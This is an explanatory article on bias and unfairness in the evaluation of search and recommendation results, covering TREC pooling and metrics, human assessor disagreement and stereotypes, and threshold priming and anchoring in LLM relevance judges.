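# Unfair evaluation of search and recommendation results: bias from human assessors, LLM judges and LLM agents

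## Who judges search results, and what makes a judgement unfair

A search engine takes a query and returns an ordered list of documents. A recommender system returns an ordered list of items such as films, jobs or products, usually without a query. In both, the component that orders the items is called the ranker. Companies and researchers change their rankers often, and to learn whether a change helped, they need the new list graded. For most of the history of information retrieval, the field that studies these systems, people did the grading by reading documents one at a time. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of it, some by labelling documents and others by simulating users.

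An evaluation is unfair when it favours some users, items or systems for reasons unrelated to how well the results serve people. Evaluators don't choose the results directly, but developers keep the changes that raise evaluators' scores, so bias in those scores can affect what people see in the next release.

### The scoring procedure

The standard method of evaluating search results dates from the 1960s, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at Cranfield, in England, compared ways of indexing documents, using a collection of 1,400 documents and 225 requests. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 1992, applied the method on a much larger scale. The article *TREC* explains that the method uses a test collection with three parts: a set of documents, a set of queries (which TREC calls "topics"), and relevance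 judgements, which are labels recording how well a document meets the need behind a query. Research groups run their systems on the same queries and submit ranked lists. Assessors, the people who make the relevance judgements, read documents from those lists, and a program scores every list against their labels. Researchers can reuse the labels years later to test a new ranker without hiring more assessors.

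A standard TREC collection holds 800,000 to a million documents, too many for assessors to read, and a random sample would contain almost nothing relevant. NIST therefore merges the top documents from every list for each query, usually the top 100, into a pool, and assessors read only that pool. The scoring program counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes how assessors judged results in a contest with two search tasks, for which 15 groups submitted 75 runs. A run is one system's result lists for all the queries. In the passage task, the systems searched 8.8 million short passages for each of 200 test queries, and NIST picked 52 of those queries for judging. For each query, an assessor read the top ten results from every run, then 100 more passages chosen by HiCAL, a program that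 uses the labels so far to predict which unread passage is most likely to be relevant. If relevant passages kept turning up, the assessor kept reading. The labels ran from 0 (irrelevant) through 1 (on the topic, but no answer) and 2 (an answer, perhaps unclear or buried) to 3 (the exact answer, in a passage about nothing else).

NIST then dropped queries with fewer than three relevant passages, and those where more than 60% of what the assessor had read was relevant, since such a high share suggests that many more relevant passages had not been read. That left 43 queries and 9,260 labels. The best run that used a pretrained language model beat the best traditional keyword run by 37.4%. The same assessor judged a given query in both tasks, so one person's opinion determined what counted as relevant to it.

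Turning labels into a score takes a measure. The simplest is precision, the share of returned items that are relevant: seven relevant documents in the top ten make a precision of 0.7. Precision needs yes-or-no labels, and it gives a system the same credit for a good document at rank ten as for one at rank one. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, proposed measures that add up graded relevance down the list and discount what comes late. Their normalised version, nDCG, was the main measure in the 2019 track, with a cut-off at ten results:

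$$\mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{10} g(r)/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{10} g^*(r)/\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here *g(r)* is the gain from the item at rank *r*, which in the simplest case is its grade. *g\*(r)* is the gain at the same rank in an ideal list, which sorts all the known relevant documents from best to worst. Suppose only two documents are relevant, with grades 3 and 2, and a system returns grades 2, 0 and 3 in that order. Its discounted sum is 2 + 0 + 3/2 = 3.5. The ideal order gives 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so the score is 3.5/4.26 = 0.82.

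The ideal list comes from the same labels as the score. If the evaluator overlooks a set of good documents, the ideal list leaves them out too, so a system that never finds them can still score a perfect 1.

Organisers want a ranking of the systems, so they average each system's score over the queries and sort by that average. Lecture slides from NIST defend the Cranfield method against critics on the grounds that its goal is to compare systems and its scores are relative. An evaluator who is equally generous to every system may therefore do little harm.

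### People, LLM judges and LLM agents

An assessor receives a document and a statement of what the searcher wants, and returns a grade. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to do the same job. Its prompt contains the query, the document's text and the grading instructions, and it returns the grade as text. Replacing assessors with LLM judges is easy and tempting because the pool, the measure and the final table can stay the same. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reviews how far this has gone. Microsoft's Bing has used LLMs for relevance labels alongside expert human labellers since late 2022, and a 2024 TREC track used them to label results automatically.

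An LLM agent is a language model that acts over several steps, with memory or tools. Evaluators use it to simulate a person searching or receiving recommendations. The agent typically receives a persona (a description of that person's age, tastes, personality or history) and a page of results, and it responds by clicking, rating, entering a new query or giving up. Evaluators compute the score from this behaviour rather than from document labels, so outsiders have no labels to check.

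### Agreement on labels and agreement on order

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing it with human assessors. Balog and colleagues distinguish between comparing their individual labels and comparing the system rankings those labels produce.

For labels a common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*p_o* is the observed share of matching labels, and *p_e* is the share expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each label. Suppose an assessor and an LLM judge each mark 20 of 100 documents relevant, and 10 documents are marked relevant by both. They also agree that 70 are irrelevant, so their labels match on 80% of the documents. If each had assigned its 20 "relevant" labels at random, they would be expected to match on 68%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The correction matters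 in search because most documents are irrelevant to most queries, so a judge that labels every document irrelevant would still match the assessor most of the time.

For the order of systems the usual statistic is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both evaluators put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (*D*), and, leaving ties aside, divide the difference by the number of pairs among *n* systems:

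$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A tau of 1 means identical order, −1 means complete reversal, and 0 means no relation. Tau can be high even when the labels disagree considerably, and people who defend LLM judges often rely on this fact.

Tau, which measures how closely two rankings of the same systems agree, should be used with care. Craswell and colleagues warn that a typical TREC contest has some very good runs and some very poor ones, and almost any labels will put the first group above the second. The 2019 passage task had 37 runs, which make 666 pairs, so swapping the winner and the runner-up lowers tau only from 1 to 0.997. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, reports a larger change that tau also barely registered, in a 2020 contest on Covid-19 literature. When a second round of judging added labels, the old and new rankings of the first-round runs had a tau of 0.945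 (using precision at five), yet one run fell 33 places. Agreement on the easy pairs doesn't help a developer compare two versions of one ranker. Balog and colleagues point out that adding more systems, and more varied ones, can raise the correlation even when the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

### Users, items and systems

Neither statistic records who loses when evaluators disagree. There are three possible losers.

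User unfairness means that the evaluation represents the needs or behaviour of some groups of users worse than others. Suppose an assessor with a medical background gives a dense clinical page a 3 and a plain-language page a 1. A reader without that background might well reverse the grades, and a ranker that puts the plain-language page first for this reader would score worse. The NIST slides list the idea that a single set of judgements can represent the whole user population as one of the assumptions of the Cranfield tradition. Better average accuracy would not necessarily fix this, because different things satisfy different people. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, note that users also care about variety, novelty and pleasant surprise, and that the mix may differ between demographic groups.

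Item unfairness means that the evaluation undervalues some items, or the people and firms that provide them, relative to equally relevant ones. Providers then lose exposure, the attention an item can expect from its place in the list. Small errors can greatly reduce exposure. Fang and colleagues retell an example in which a system ranks six job candidates with scores from 0.82 to 0.77. The women's average score is only 0.03 below the men's, but sorting by score produces a gap of 0.32 in average exposure, because attention falls steeply down the page while the scores hardly differ.

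Relevance labels also affect providers when someone audits a ranking for fairness. Many fairness measures count a ranking as fair if each item or group gets exposure in proportion to its relevance, so relevance stands in for what the item or group deserves. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, argue that the field adopted this stand-in largely for convenience. Relevance began as a way of ordering results for the searcher's benefit, and nobody had shown that it also measures what a job applicant or a seller deserves. If the labels underrate a group, an audit that relies on them will count the group's lower exposure as fair.

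System unfairness means that the evaluation favours one type of retrieval system for reasons other than its usefulness to people. It can arise even when every label is correct. Pooling credits a system only for relevant documents that were chosen for assessors to read, so Voorhees asks that a test collection show no bias against the systems that helped to build it and be fair to systems that did not. In her example, a multi-armed bandit method chose which documents assessors should read next by going back to whichever run had been yielding the most relevant ones. For one topic with 324 known relevant documents, a single run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, and a third of the relevant documents in the resulting set came from that run alone. Assessors found plenty of relevant documents, but the set favoured the kind that one system was good at finding. Voorhees concludes that a collection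 needs an unbiased set of relevant documents, which may well be smaller than the largest set the budget could buy.

Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, found that a pool of ordinary depth can also yield a biased set of relevant documents once the collection grows large enough. In a huge collection, documents that repeat the query's words can fill the top ranks of every list, so the pool doesn't reach the documents below them, and a system that finds good documents with different wording gets no credit for them. This may have kept neural rankers' scores low for a while. Craswell and colleagues offer two possible reasons why deep learning did so well in 2019 when some earlier studies had doubted it: the models had far more training data, and their results were in the pool for assessors to read.

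### Why uneven error matters more than random error

All evaluators make mistakes. How much the mistakes matter depends on where they fall, and a very small case is enough to show it.

Six documents are relevant to a query. Provider A supplies three of them (A1, A2, A3) and provider B supplies the other three (B1, B2, B3). System X returns A1, A2, B1 and B2. System Y returns A1, A2, A3 and one irrelevant document. With correct labels, X has a precision of 4/4 and Y has 3/4. If a judge wrongly rejects B1 and B2, X's precision falls to 2/4 while Y's stays at 3/4, so the worse system scores higher. Using nDCG, a better measure, does not correct this. With yes-or-no labels and a cut-off at four, the same errors lower X's nDCG from 1 to 0.64, while Y's stays at 0.83.

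A careless judge would rarely put Y ahead. There are fifteen ways to reject two of the six relevant documents. X still wins in eight of them, the systems tie in six, and Y wins only when the judge rejects B1 and B2. Kappa is 0.36 in all fifteen cases because the judge always matches the true labels on five of the seven documents, whether the errors are spread across both providers or fall entirely on B.

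Suppose the pattern repeats over thousands of queries. If the judge rejects two relevant documents at random each time, X will average 0.67 and Y 0.50. Both scores are too low, but X is correctly ranked above Y, and more queries make that order more certain. If the judge's two errors always fall on B's documents, X still averages 0.67 but Y averages 0.75, so more queries increase confidence in the wrong order. This is uneven error, meaning labelling error whose size or direction differs between groups.

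The reversal depends on X and Y showing different amounts of B's material. If both had returned the same mix, the judge's bias against B would have lowered both scores equally and not changed which system scored higher. B would still have been harmed, because the judge's labels also affect the exposure audit. With correct labels, B supplies half the relevant documents and deserves half the exposure. After the judge rejects two of B's documents, only four documents count as relevant and one of them is B's, so B's deserved share falls to a quarter. X gives B two places out of four, so it now seems to give B twice the exposure it deserves.

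Allowing for attention makes the problem worse. B's documents are at ranks three and four in X's list, where they collect about 36% of the attention under the logarithmic discount that nDCG uses. X therefore under-exposes B if B deserves half the attention, but appears to over-expose B if the faulty labels put its share at a quarter. One measure that Balagopalan and colleagues describe divides A's exposure per unit of relevance by B's, so that 1 means parity. The faulty labels move it from 1.75, which favours A, to 0.58, which favours B. An engineer who trusted those labels and tried to make X fairer would push B further down.

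### Bias and unfairness

The example relied on a set of true labels, which real evaluations lack. Without them, "bias" and "unfairness" are harder to define.

One framework for retrieval with LLMs treats both as a mismatch between two distributions. Let *R̂* be the results a system produces and *R* the results it ought to produce. Something has gone wrong when

$$P(\hat{R}) \neq P(R)$$

over all users. The difference lies in where the target comes from. Bias is a departure from an objective target, the facts of the matter. Unfairness is a departure from a subjective one, which reflects human values and moves as they move. An LLM judge that prefers whichever answer comes first in its prompt is biased under this scheme, as is one that prefers longer answers or its own. A simulated user that imitates some groups of people badly is unfair to users, and the framework places the difficulty of crediting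 the provider behind a machine-generated item under unfairness to items.

The framework covers every case with one formula and suggests a remedy, which is to move the first distribution towards the second. But its two targets are hard to separate. It puts popularity bias, the tendency to choose well-known items too often, on the objective side, yet this bias hurts lesser-known providers, and how much exposure they deserve is a question of values. *Fairness in Search Systems* instead defines bias as an observable trait that carries no verdict, and fairness as the ethical judgement of its effects. In this sense, a restaurant search that favours nearby places is biased without being objectionable. Others reject this neutral definition of bias. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a paper on LLMs as academic gatekeepers, notes that foundational critiques of language technology treat "bias" as itself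 a normative concept, concerned with social hierarchy and harm to particular communities.

A more workable approach separates the mechanism of bias from the party that fairness is meant to protect. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) sorts research in a grid by mechanism and by protected party (users, items or both). The grid allows for one mechanism harming several parties, and its empty cells show what researchers have neglected. For example, many studies cover social and attribute bias on the user side, but the survey marks the item side as rarely studied explicitly. The grid suits evaluators as well as recommenders. "The judge rejects B's documents" describes a mechanism but doesn't specify who is harmed, which could be B, B's readers, system X or all three.

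Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that objective relevance scores exist, because relevance depends on whose need is considered, and the searcher, the provider and the platform may each want something different. In practice, evaluations treat the assessors' judgements as correct. For each query in the 2019 passage task, one person at NIST graded the passages, and a second person might have graded them differently.

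## Human assessors: disagreement, order effects and stereotypes

Two people who grade the same passage for the same query often give it different grades. One may have understood the query differently, be tired, or have become stricter after reading ten excellent passages. One may also rate a passage about cleaning as more relevant because it mentions a housewife. These causes need different remedies, although researchers often group them together as the subjectivity of relevance. Different readings of a query can all be correct, so evaluators have to decide whose reading to use. Fatigue and document order cause errors that better procedures can reduce. Stereotypes also cause errors, but hiring more assessors may not help because many of them may hold the same stereotypes.

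### Different readings of one query

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether disagreement between assessors changes the outcome of a comparison between systems. The main experiment used 48 topics from the TREC-4 contest and 14 NIST assessors. Each topic had a primary assessor, and two more assessors independently judged a sample of up to 200 of its relevant documents and 200 irrelevant ones. The assessors disagreed a lot. For any two of them, the documents both marked relevant made up only 42% to 49% of those at least one marked relevant.

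Picking one of three assessors for each of 48 topics gives 3^48 possible sets of labels. Voorhees ranked the TREC-4 systems using many of these sets and compared the rankings. The systems' scores changed with the choice of assessor, but their order hardly did. NIST's slides on the experiment give a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938. Results were similar with other queries, measures and groups of assessors. Researchers have since relied on this finding to justify paying for only one assessor per query.

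*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the 2019 passage task. The 2019 queries are about eight words long and, unlike many older TREC topics, have no paragraph describing what the searcher wanted, so assessors must guess. Eight retrieval academics, two for each of the 43 queries, graded every passage that had originally received at least a 1, plus a sample of 800 that had been judged irrelevant. They did not see the old grades.

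Overlap, the share of judgements in common, was only 0.15, against about 0.4 in Voorhees's experiment in the 1990s. The finer scale accounts for most of the drop, since overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48 when Parry and colleagues reduced the four grades to relevant and irrelevant. The second assessor also tended to grade passages one grade lower than the first. The sampling probably explains part of this, because most passages were chosen because the first assessor had graded them highly, so a new grade was more likely to be lower than higher.

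The assessors also wrote down how they had understood each query, which explains some of the disagreement. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty in articulating speech), one assessor imagined someone whose brother or sister has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who knows the terms and needs only the link between the two conditions, and so rejected nearly every passage. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors wanted a distance or travel time, but they differed over passages that said only that the airport is near Paris. This difference alone brought agreement on that query close to chance. The ratings of nine passages went from irrelevant to perfect. Some of these passages answered a query such as "do goldfish grow" but called the fish only "they", and the assessors had no common rule for passages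 that make sense only in context.

Despite all this, the order of systems was again fairly stable. Tau was 0.897 when Parry and colleagues mixed the original labels with the new ones, and 0.879 when they used only the new ones. They list Voorhees's correlation as 0.890, lower than the 0.938 on NIST's slides. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) also gives a lower figure, 0.9, but for a different comparison, between the TREC assessors' labels and a set another team made by searching interactively. The 0.890 may come from that comparison. If so, the newer collection is slightly less stable than TREC-4 and about as stable as the collection used in that comparison.

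Some systems still changed places in the ranking under the new labels. Many search systems use a fast method to pick candidates and a slower model to reorder them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, fell significantly when it reordered candidates picked by BM25, a traditional keyword formula, but held its place better when a neural model picked them. Traditional keyword systems mostly kept their positions, and some small neural models rose.

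Parry and colleagues suspected that rankers had overfitted to the 2019 labels. Developers have used those labels for years to choose models, and then used the chosen models to train new ones, so rankers may have gradually adapted to the opinions of the people who judged those 43 queries. GPT-4o's fall is weak evidence for this, because Parry and colleagues attribute it mainly to position bias, which is sensitivity to the order in which the model receives the candidates. Position bias would explain why the first stage mattered so much.

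Their human ceiling is better evidence that the collection is becoming less useful. They treated the new assessors as a search system, ranking the passages by the assessors' average grades and scoring that ranking against the original labels. The ranking reached an nDCG@10 of 0.81. Two informed people who had read the passages carefully could not score 1, because the original assessor had wanted something else. The best rankers already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A ranker that reached 0.90 would be matching the original assessor's preferences more closely than other people can, and its higher score might not mean better results for anyone else. A panel other than these eight academics would give a somewhat different ceiling.

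### Individual and shared bias

These experiments show that one assessor's labels can usually replace another's when the aim is to rank systems. They don't show that the labels are fair. A simple model of a label makes the difference clear:

$$\ell_{ad} = t_d + s_g + u_{ag} + e_{ad}$$

Here *ℓ* is the grade that assessor *a* gives document *d*, which belongs to group *g* (for example, pages from one provider). The term *t* is the grade the document merits for the users in question. The error *s* is common to all assessors, *u* is this assessor's own leaning for or against the group, and *e* is a random slip. A re-judging experiment compares two assessors, *a* and *b*, on the same document:

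$$\ell_{ad} - \ell_{bd} = (u_{ag} - u_{bg}) + (e_{ad} - e_{bd})$$

The merited grade and the shared error *s* both cancel out, so *s*, however large, does not affect overlap, kappa or the tau between assessors.

Suppose system X deserves an average grade of 2.0 and system Y deserves 1.9, and provider B supplies 60% of X's results and 20% of Y's. First, suppose each assessor has a personal leaning for or against B that is added to the grades of B's pages, and that these leanings are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. A single assessor would have a 31% chance of ranking Y above X. If 14 assessors divided the queries equally, their leanings would largely cancel, and the chance would fall to about 3%. Adding queries without adding assessors would not reduce that risk, because each assessor would have the same leaning on the new queries.

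If every assessor marks B's pages down by half a grade, X's average falls to 1.7 and Y's to 1.8. The assessors then all wrongly rate Y as better, even though the tau between them is 1. The same limit applies when developers use human labels to correct a model, since the labels include any error the assessors share.

Some of Parry and colleagues' figures suggest that people who work in the same setting do share a standard. On the four-grade scale, overlap between the two new assessors of a query was 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.15 when the original labels were included. Cohen's kappa shows a smaller difference in the same direction, at 0.19 to 0.27 compared with 0.11 to 0.19. The new assessors were all retrieval academics who had the same instructions and search engine for looking things up. Their agreement may reflect this common background more than any insight into what searchers wanted.

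Differences in expertise can also divide assessors. In *Relevance assessment*, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues compared task experts who had written the topics, task experts who had not, and people who were neither task experts nor topic writers. They found little agreement among the three groups. If an evaluation hires only non-experts, they could therefore consistently apply a standard that differs from the experts', and comparing their judgments with one another would not reveal the difference. Voorhees found that different groups of assessors ranked systems similarly, which is some reassurance, but only about biases that those groups did not share.

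When assessors all interpret a query the same way, their grades can harm users even if nobody makes a mistake. In a pilot study, Parry and colleagues' assessors struggled with the query "dog day afternoon meaning", which could refer to the phrase or the film. Assessors from outside the United States generally found American topics difficult. If everyone on a panel thinks of the film first, they will all give low grades to pages about the phrase. Whichever ranker wins will then give poor results to searchers who wanted the phrase, and the panel's high agreement will make the evaluation look sound. A mixed panel would favor different interpretations on different queries, but having only one assessor per query would still hide the conflict within each query.

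### Errors from the judging situation

When two assessors label a document differently, we can't tell from their labels whether they interpreted it differently or one of them made a mistake. Scholer and colleagues therefore compared the labels each assessor gave to duplicate documents, such as copies of the same web page or newswire stories sent out twice, which should get the same label. In TREC collections spanning eight years of contests, assessors gave different labels to between 15% and 24% of duplicate pairs in which at least one copy had been marked relevant. In the web collections, most of the inconsistent pairs had one copy labelled irrelevant and the other partly relevant.

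The assessors seem to have forgotten their earlier standard or changed it as they went. In one web collection, they judged an average of about 207 other documents between two copies of the same document when they gave both copies the same label, and 457 when they didn't. Seeing similar documents in between made them more likely to label both copies the same. Another team judged one collection through repeated searches, which bring similar documents together, and labeled 8% of duplicate pairs inconsistently, compared with 16% for the TREC assessors.

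Assessors also tended to repeat their previous label. In one web collection, when a document was labeled relevant, the next one was too 42% of the time, compared with 20% overall. The cause could be that relevant documents sit next to each other in the collection, so Scholer and colleagues looked at duplicates that had received conflicting labels. The probability that the second copy was labeled relevant rose from 3% to 8% when the document just before it had been labeled relevant.

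In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) tested whether relevance grades are affected by anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on whatever information came first. For each of 400 Bing search queries, they randomly chose three documents, two as anchors and one as the target. Of 220 professional assessors, one group graded only the targets. Two other groups graded an anchor before the target, with a different anchor for each group. Three assessors graded each document as Bad, Good or Perfect, and the majority grade became its label. Since all groups graded the same targets, any consistent difference between their target grades should come from the anchor.

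The distribution of labels changed after all three kinds of anchor. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far two distributions differ, was 80.49 after a Good anchor, 8.91 after a Bad one and 6.76 after a Perfect one. (The printed p-values don't match the stated two degrees of freedom, but all three results are significant with the correct p-values, the largest of which is about 0.03.) After a Good or Perfect anchor, assessors were most likely to give the target the same label as the anchor. But after a Bad anchor, they were less likely to choose Bad than people who had seen no anchor.

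Threshold priming acts over a longer run of documents than anchoring does. Shokouhi and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Scholer and others in which assessors who began with many highly relevant documents gave lower grades to later ones, and those who began with poor documents graded more generously. This is the opposite of the effect of a Good anchor, but the two findings are compatible. One good document makes the assessor expect another like it, while a long run of good documents raises the standard for what counts as good, so the two effects can act on the same page in opposite directions. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) looks for threshold priming in LLM judges.

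Companies also infer relevance from how long people stay on a page after clicking, and this measure has a related problem. Using six weeks of Bing logs, Shokouhi and colleagues found that searchers who left their first result within 15 seconds also left the second one quickly 46% more often than chance would predict. Poor results often appear together, so the researchers also compared visits to the same pages with and without an earlier click, and the time spent on them still differed. Impatient people may account for some of this, since the logs, unlike the experiment with assessors, did not assign anchors at random.

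Order effects are fairly harmless if they fall on documents at random, but some judging procedures make them fall more heavily on some kinds of document than others. TREC assessors traditionally read documents sorted by identification number, which in the newspaper collections grouped them by source, with Associated Press stories early and *Los Angeles Times* stories late. If an assessor grows stricter during the day, they will judge the later source more harshly on topic after topic.

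To check whether early and late judgements favour the same systems, Scholer and colleagues split each topic's relevant documents into those the assessor had read early and those read late, then ranked the TREC systems with each half. The tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.396 to 0.702 across eight contests, well below the values near 0.9 for rankings based on different assessors' judgements. Smaller sets of labels lower tau anyway, so random halves are the fairer comparison. For the 2006 contest, 1,000 random splits gave taus between 0.764 and 0.946, while the split by reading order gave 0.609. In TREC-8, only three of the top ten systems were the same in both halves. Changing standards may have caused some of this, but so may differences between sources, because a system could be better at finding stories from one newspaper than from another, and the data cannot separate the two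 effects.

Shuffling the documents spreads the effects of anchoring and priming over all sources and systems, though it doesn't remove them. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) explain that random order also keeps assessors from overrating documents that the systems ranked highly, which they might do if those documents came first. Older experiments give mixed evidence on how strong order effects are. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes one from 1988 in which people graded 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the best ones first graded them too low, perhaps to leave room for something better. A 2004 study found no order effect with 5 documents or with 75, but the researchers suspected that people reading 75 had become too tired to judge carefully.

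*Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) describes another way bias can enter, through crowd work. In experiments by Carsten Eickhoff, crowd workers' relevance judgements shifted towards other workers' answers when they could see them, and also depended on which other documents were on offer. Showing workers each other's answers can make evaluation less fair even as agreement rises, because one person's bias can spread to the others and their errors then no longer cancel out.

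### Gender stereotypes in relevance grades

Stereotypes are a likely source of shared bias, since people who grow up in the same society learn many of the same ones. Detecting their effect takes a different design from re-judging, in which researchers can write two versions of a document that differ only in the gender they mention. Both versions deserve the same grade, so *t* cancels out again, but this time the difference between the shared errors for the two genders remains.

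Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* They chose six queries, such as "how to become ceo" and "how to easily clean at home", from Grep-BiasIR, a dataset of 118 gender-neutral queries on subjects that attract stereotypes. Each query in the dataset has a relevant and an irrelevant document, and each document has a female, a male and a neutral version. The study used the female and male versions. Fifty workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, graded each version from 0 to 3. The table gives the average grades and the p-value for each difference.

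| Subject (expected stereotype) | Relevant: female / male | p | Irrelevant: female / male | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (female) | 0.96 / 1.02 | 0.621 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.048 |
| Career (male) | 1.62 / 1.74 | 0.690 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Child care (female) | 1.74 / 1.64 | 0.740 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.330 |
| Cognitive ability (male) | 1.70 / 1.88 | 0.346 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.346 |
| Domestic work (female) | 2.10 / 1.76 | 0.053 | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.141 |
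| Physical ability (male) | 1.38 / 1.48 | 0.628 | 0.98 / 1.30 | 0.079 |

Among the relevant documents, five of the six differences followed the stereotype, but none was statistically significant. If gender had no effect and each difference were equally likely to go either way, five or more would still follow the stereotype about 11% of the time. The largest difference was for the cleaning query, where the female version averaged 2.10 and the male version 1.76. A gender bias of that size would be serious, because it is more than a quarter of the gap between the relevant and irrelevant documents for that query. But the female version said "housewife" and the male version "houseman", and workers may have rated the male version lower because "houseman" is an unusual word.

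The only significant difference went against the stereotype. For "what is considered plus size", workers gave the irrelevant document a higher grade when it was about men. Krieg and colleagues suggest that the wording caused this, because the document presented being underweight as surprising, which may have made the male version more interesting. Chance could also explain it, since twelve independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 nearly half the time. The table also shows that the male version of the irrelevant document scored higher for all six queries, whatever the stereotype. Nobody predicted this, so it is at most a hypothesis to test with new material.

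The study was too small to settle whether stereotypes matter. With 50 grades per version and the spread that Krieg and colleagues report, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 of a grade, and every difference in the table is smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.2 with the same reliability would take about 250 people per version. Each subject also has just one query, and one pair of texts for each level of relevance, so the effect of an odd word can look like the effect of a stereotype. Adding people would not fix this, so using more of the 118 queries would help more. Krieg and colleagues state in their closing section that biased results do influence people's judgements, especially in female-related categories, but the data support only what they concede in their discussion, that they cannot draw reliable conclusions.

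They also tested whether women and men grade differently, using ten women and ten men per task and two of the queries. They found no significant interaction between the assessor's gender and the gender in the document. However, a comparison of that size would reliably detect only an interaction of about one and a half grades or more on the 0-to-3 scale, so the result doesn't justify ignoring who the assessors are.

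An assessor's attitudes may matter more than gender. Krieg and colleagues describe a 2018 image search experiment by Jahna Otterbacher and others, in which people with sexist attitudes seemed less likely than other participants to notice and report gender bias in the results. Participants were assessing bias rather than relevance, so the experiment doesn't show that their relevance grades would differ. But it suggests that a panel with equal numbers of women and men could still share a bias if most of its members hold the same attitudes.

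## How human bias reaches an LLM judge

People write the text that a language model learns from, rate the answers that developers use to tune it, and assign the labels that developers check it against. Any of these steps could pass a human bias on to an LLM judge. But a judge can also make the same mistakes as people without learning them from people. To show that a bias is inherited, researchers have to change the data or the training and see whether the bias changes too. Knowing the source helps in choosing a fix, because better labels can correct a bias that came from labels but not one caused by the layout of a prompt.

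### Threshold priming in LLM judges

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* tested whether LLM judges, like human assessors, grade documents more harshly after a run of excellent ones. The experiment used ten queries from the 2019 passage task that had at least 12 passages at every grade. Each trial placed a random set of passages that NIST had graded 2 after an opening set of passages graded either all 3 or all 0. The model received the whole batch in one prompt and graded every passage from 0 to 3. The later passages were the same with either opening, so a consistent difference in their grades had to come from the opening.

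The researchers ran 20 trials per query at each of three batch sizes. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (which the paper also calls GPT-4o) and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. For the later passages, the table shows the average grade after a poor opening minus the average grade after an excellent one, across all ten queries.

| Model | 4 opening, 4 later | 4 opening, 8 later | 8 opening, 8 later |
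|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The effect on the OpenAI models was large. With the longest batches, GPT-4 gave the later passages an average grade of 2.06 after a poor opening and 1.29 after an excellent one. For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-3.5's averages were 1.84 and 0.61. Llama2-70B showed the effect only in the shortest batches, with a slight and barely significant reversal in the longest (p = 0.049). The experiment had no batches without an opening set, so we can't tell whether poor openings raised the later grades, excellent ones lowered them, or both.

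This pattern resembles threshold priming in people, but it may have a different cause. A human assessor reads documents in turn, while the model has the whole batch in its prompt and can compare the passages directly. If it spreads out its grades to separate better passages from worse ones, it will give a decent passage a lower grade when the others are good, whether or not its training text came from people with the same bias. The paper says only that LLMs could have inherited the bias. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that LLM assessors, much like people, favour documents with more recent dates. That preference may also have a cause other than inherited human bias.

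Whatever its origin, priming can make an evaluation unfair to the systems being compared. If an organiser fills each batch with results from one system, a strong system's passages will mostly follow other good passages and so lose marks, while a weak system's few good passages will mostly follow poor ones and gain marks. Grading one passage per prompt avoids this, but the judge then has to process the instructions again for every passage.

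### Tests on newer models

*Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design on 49 queries from the 2021 and 2022 contests. It mainly examined whether personality prompts reduce priming. The models, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, were again fairly old. Nobody seems to have published a priming test for relevance judging on models from 2025 or 2026.

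The closest test on newer models concerns anchoring in the grading of written answers. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts, such as summaries and code reviews, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier attempt's score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole shift.

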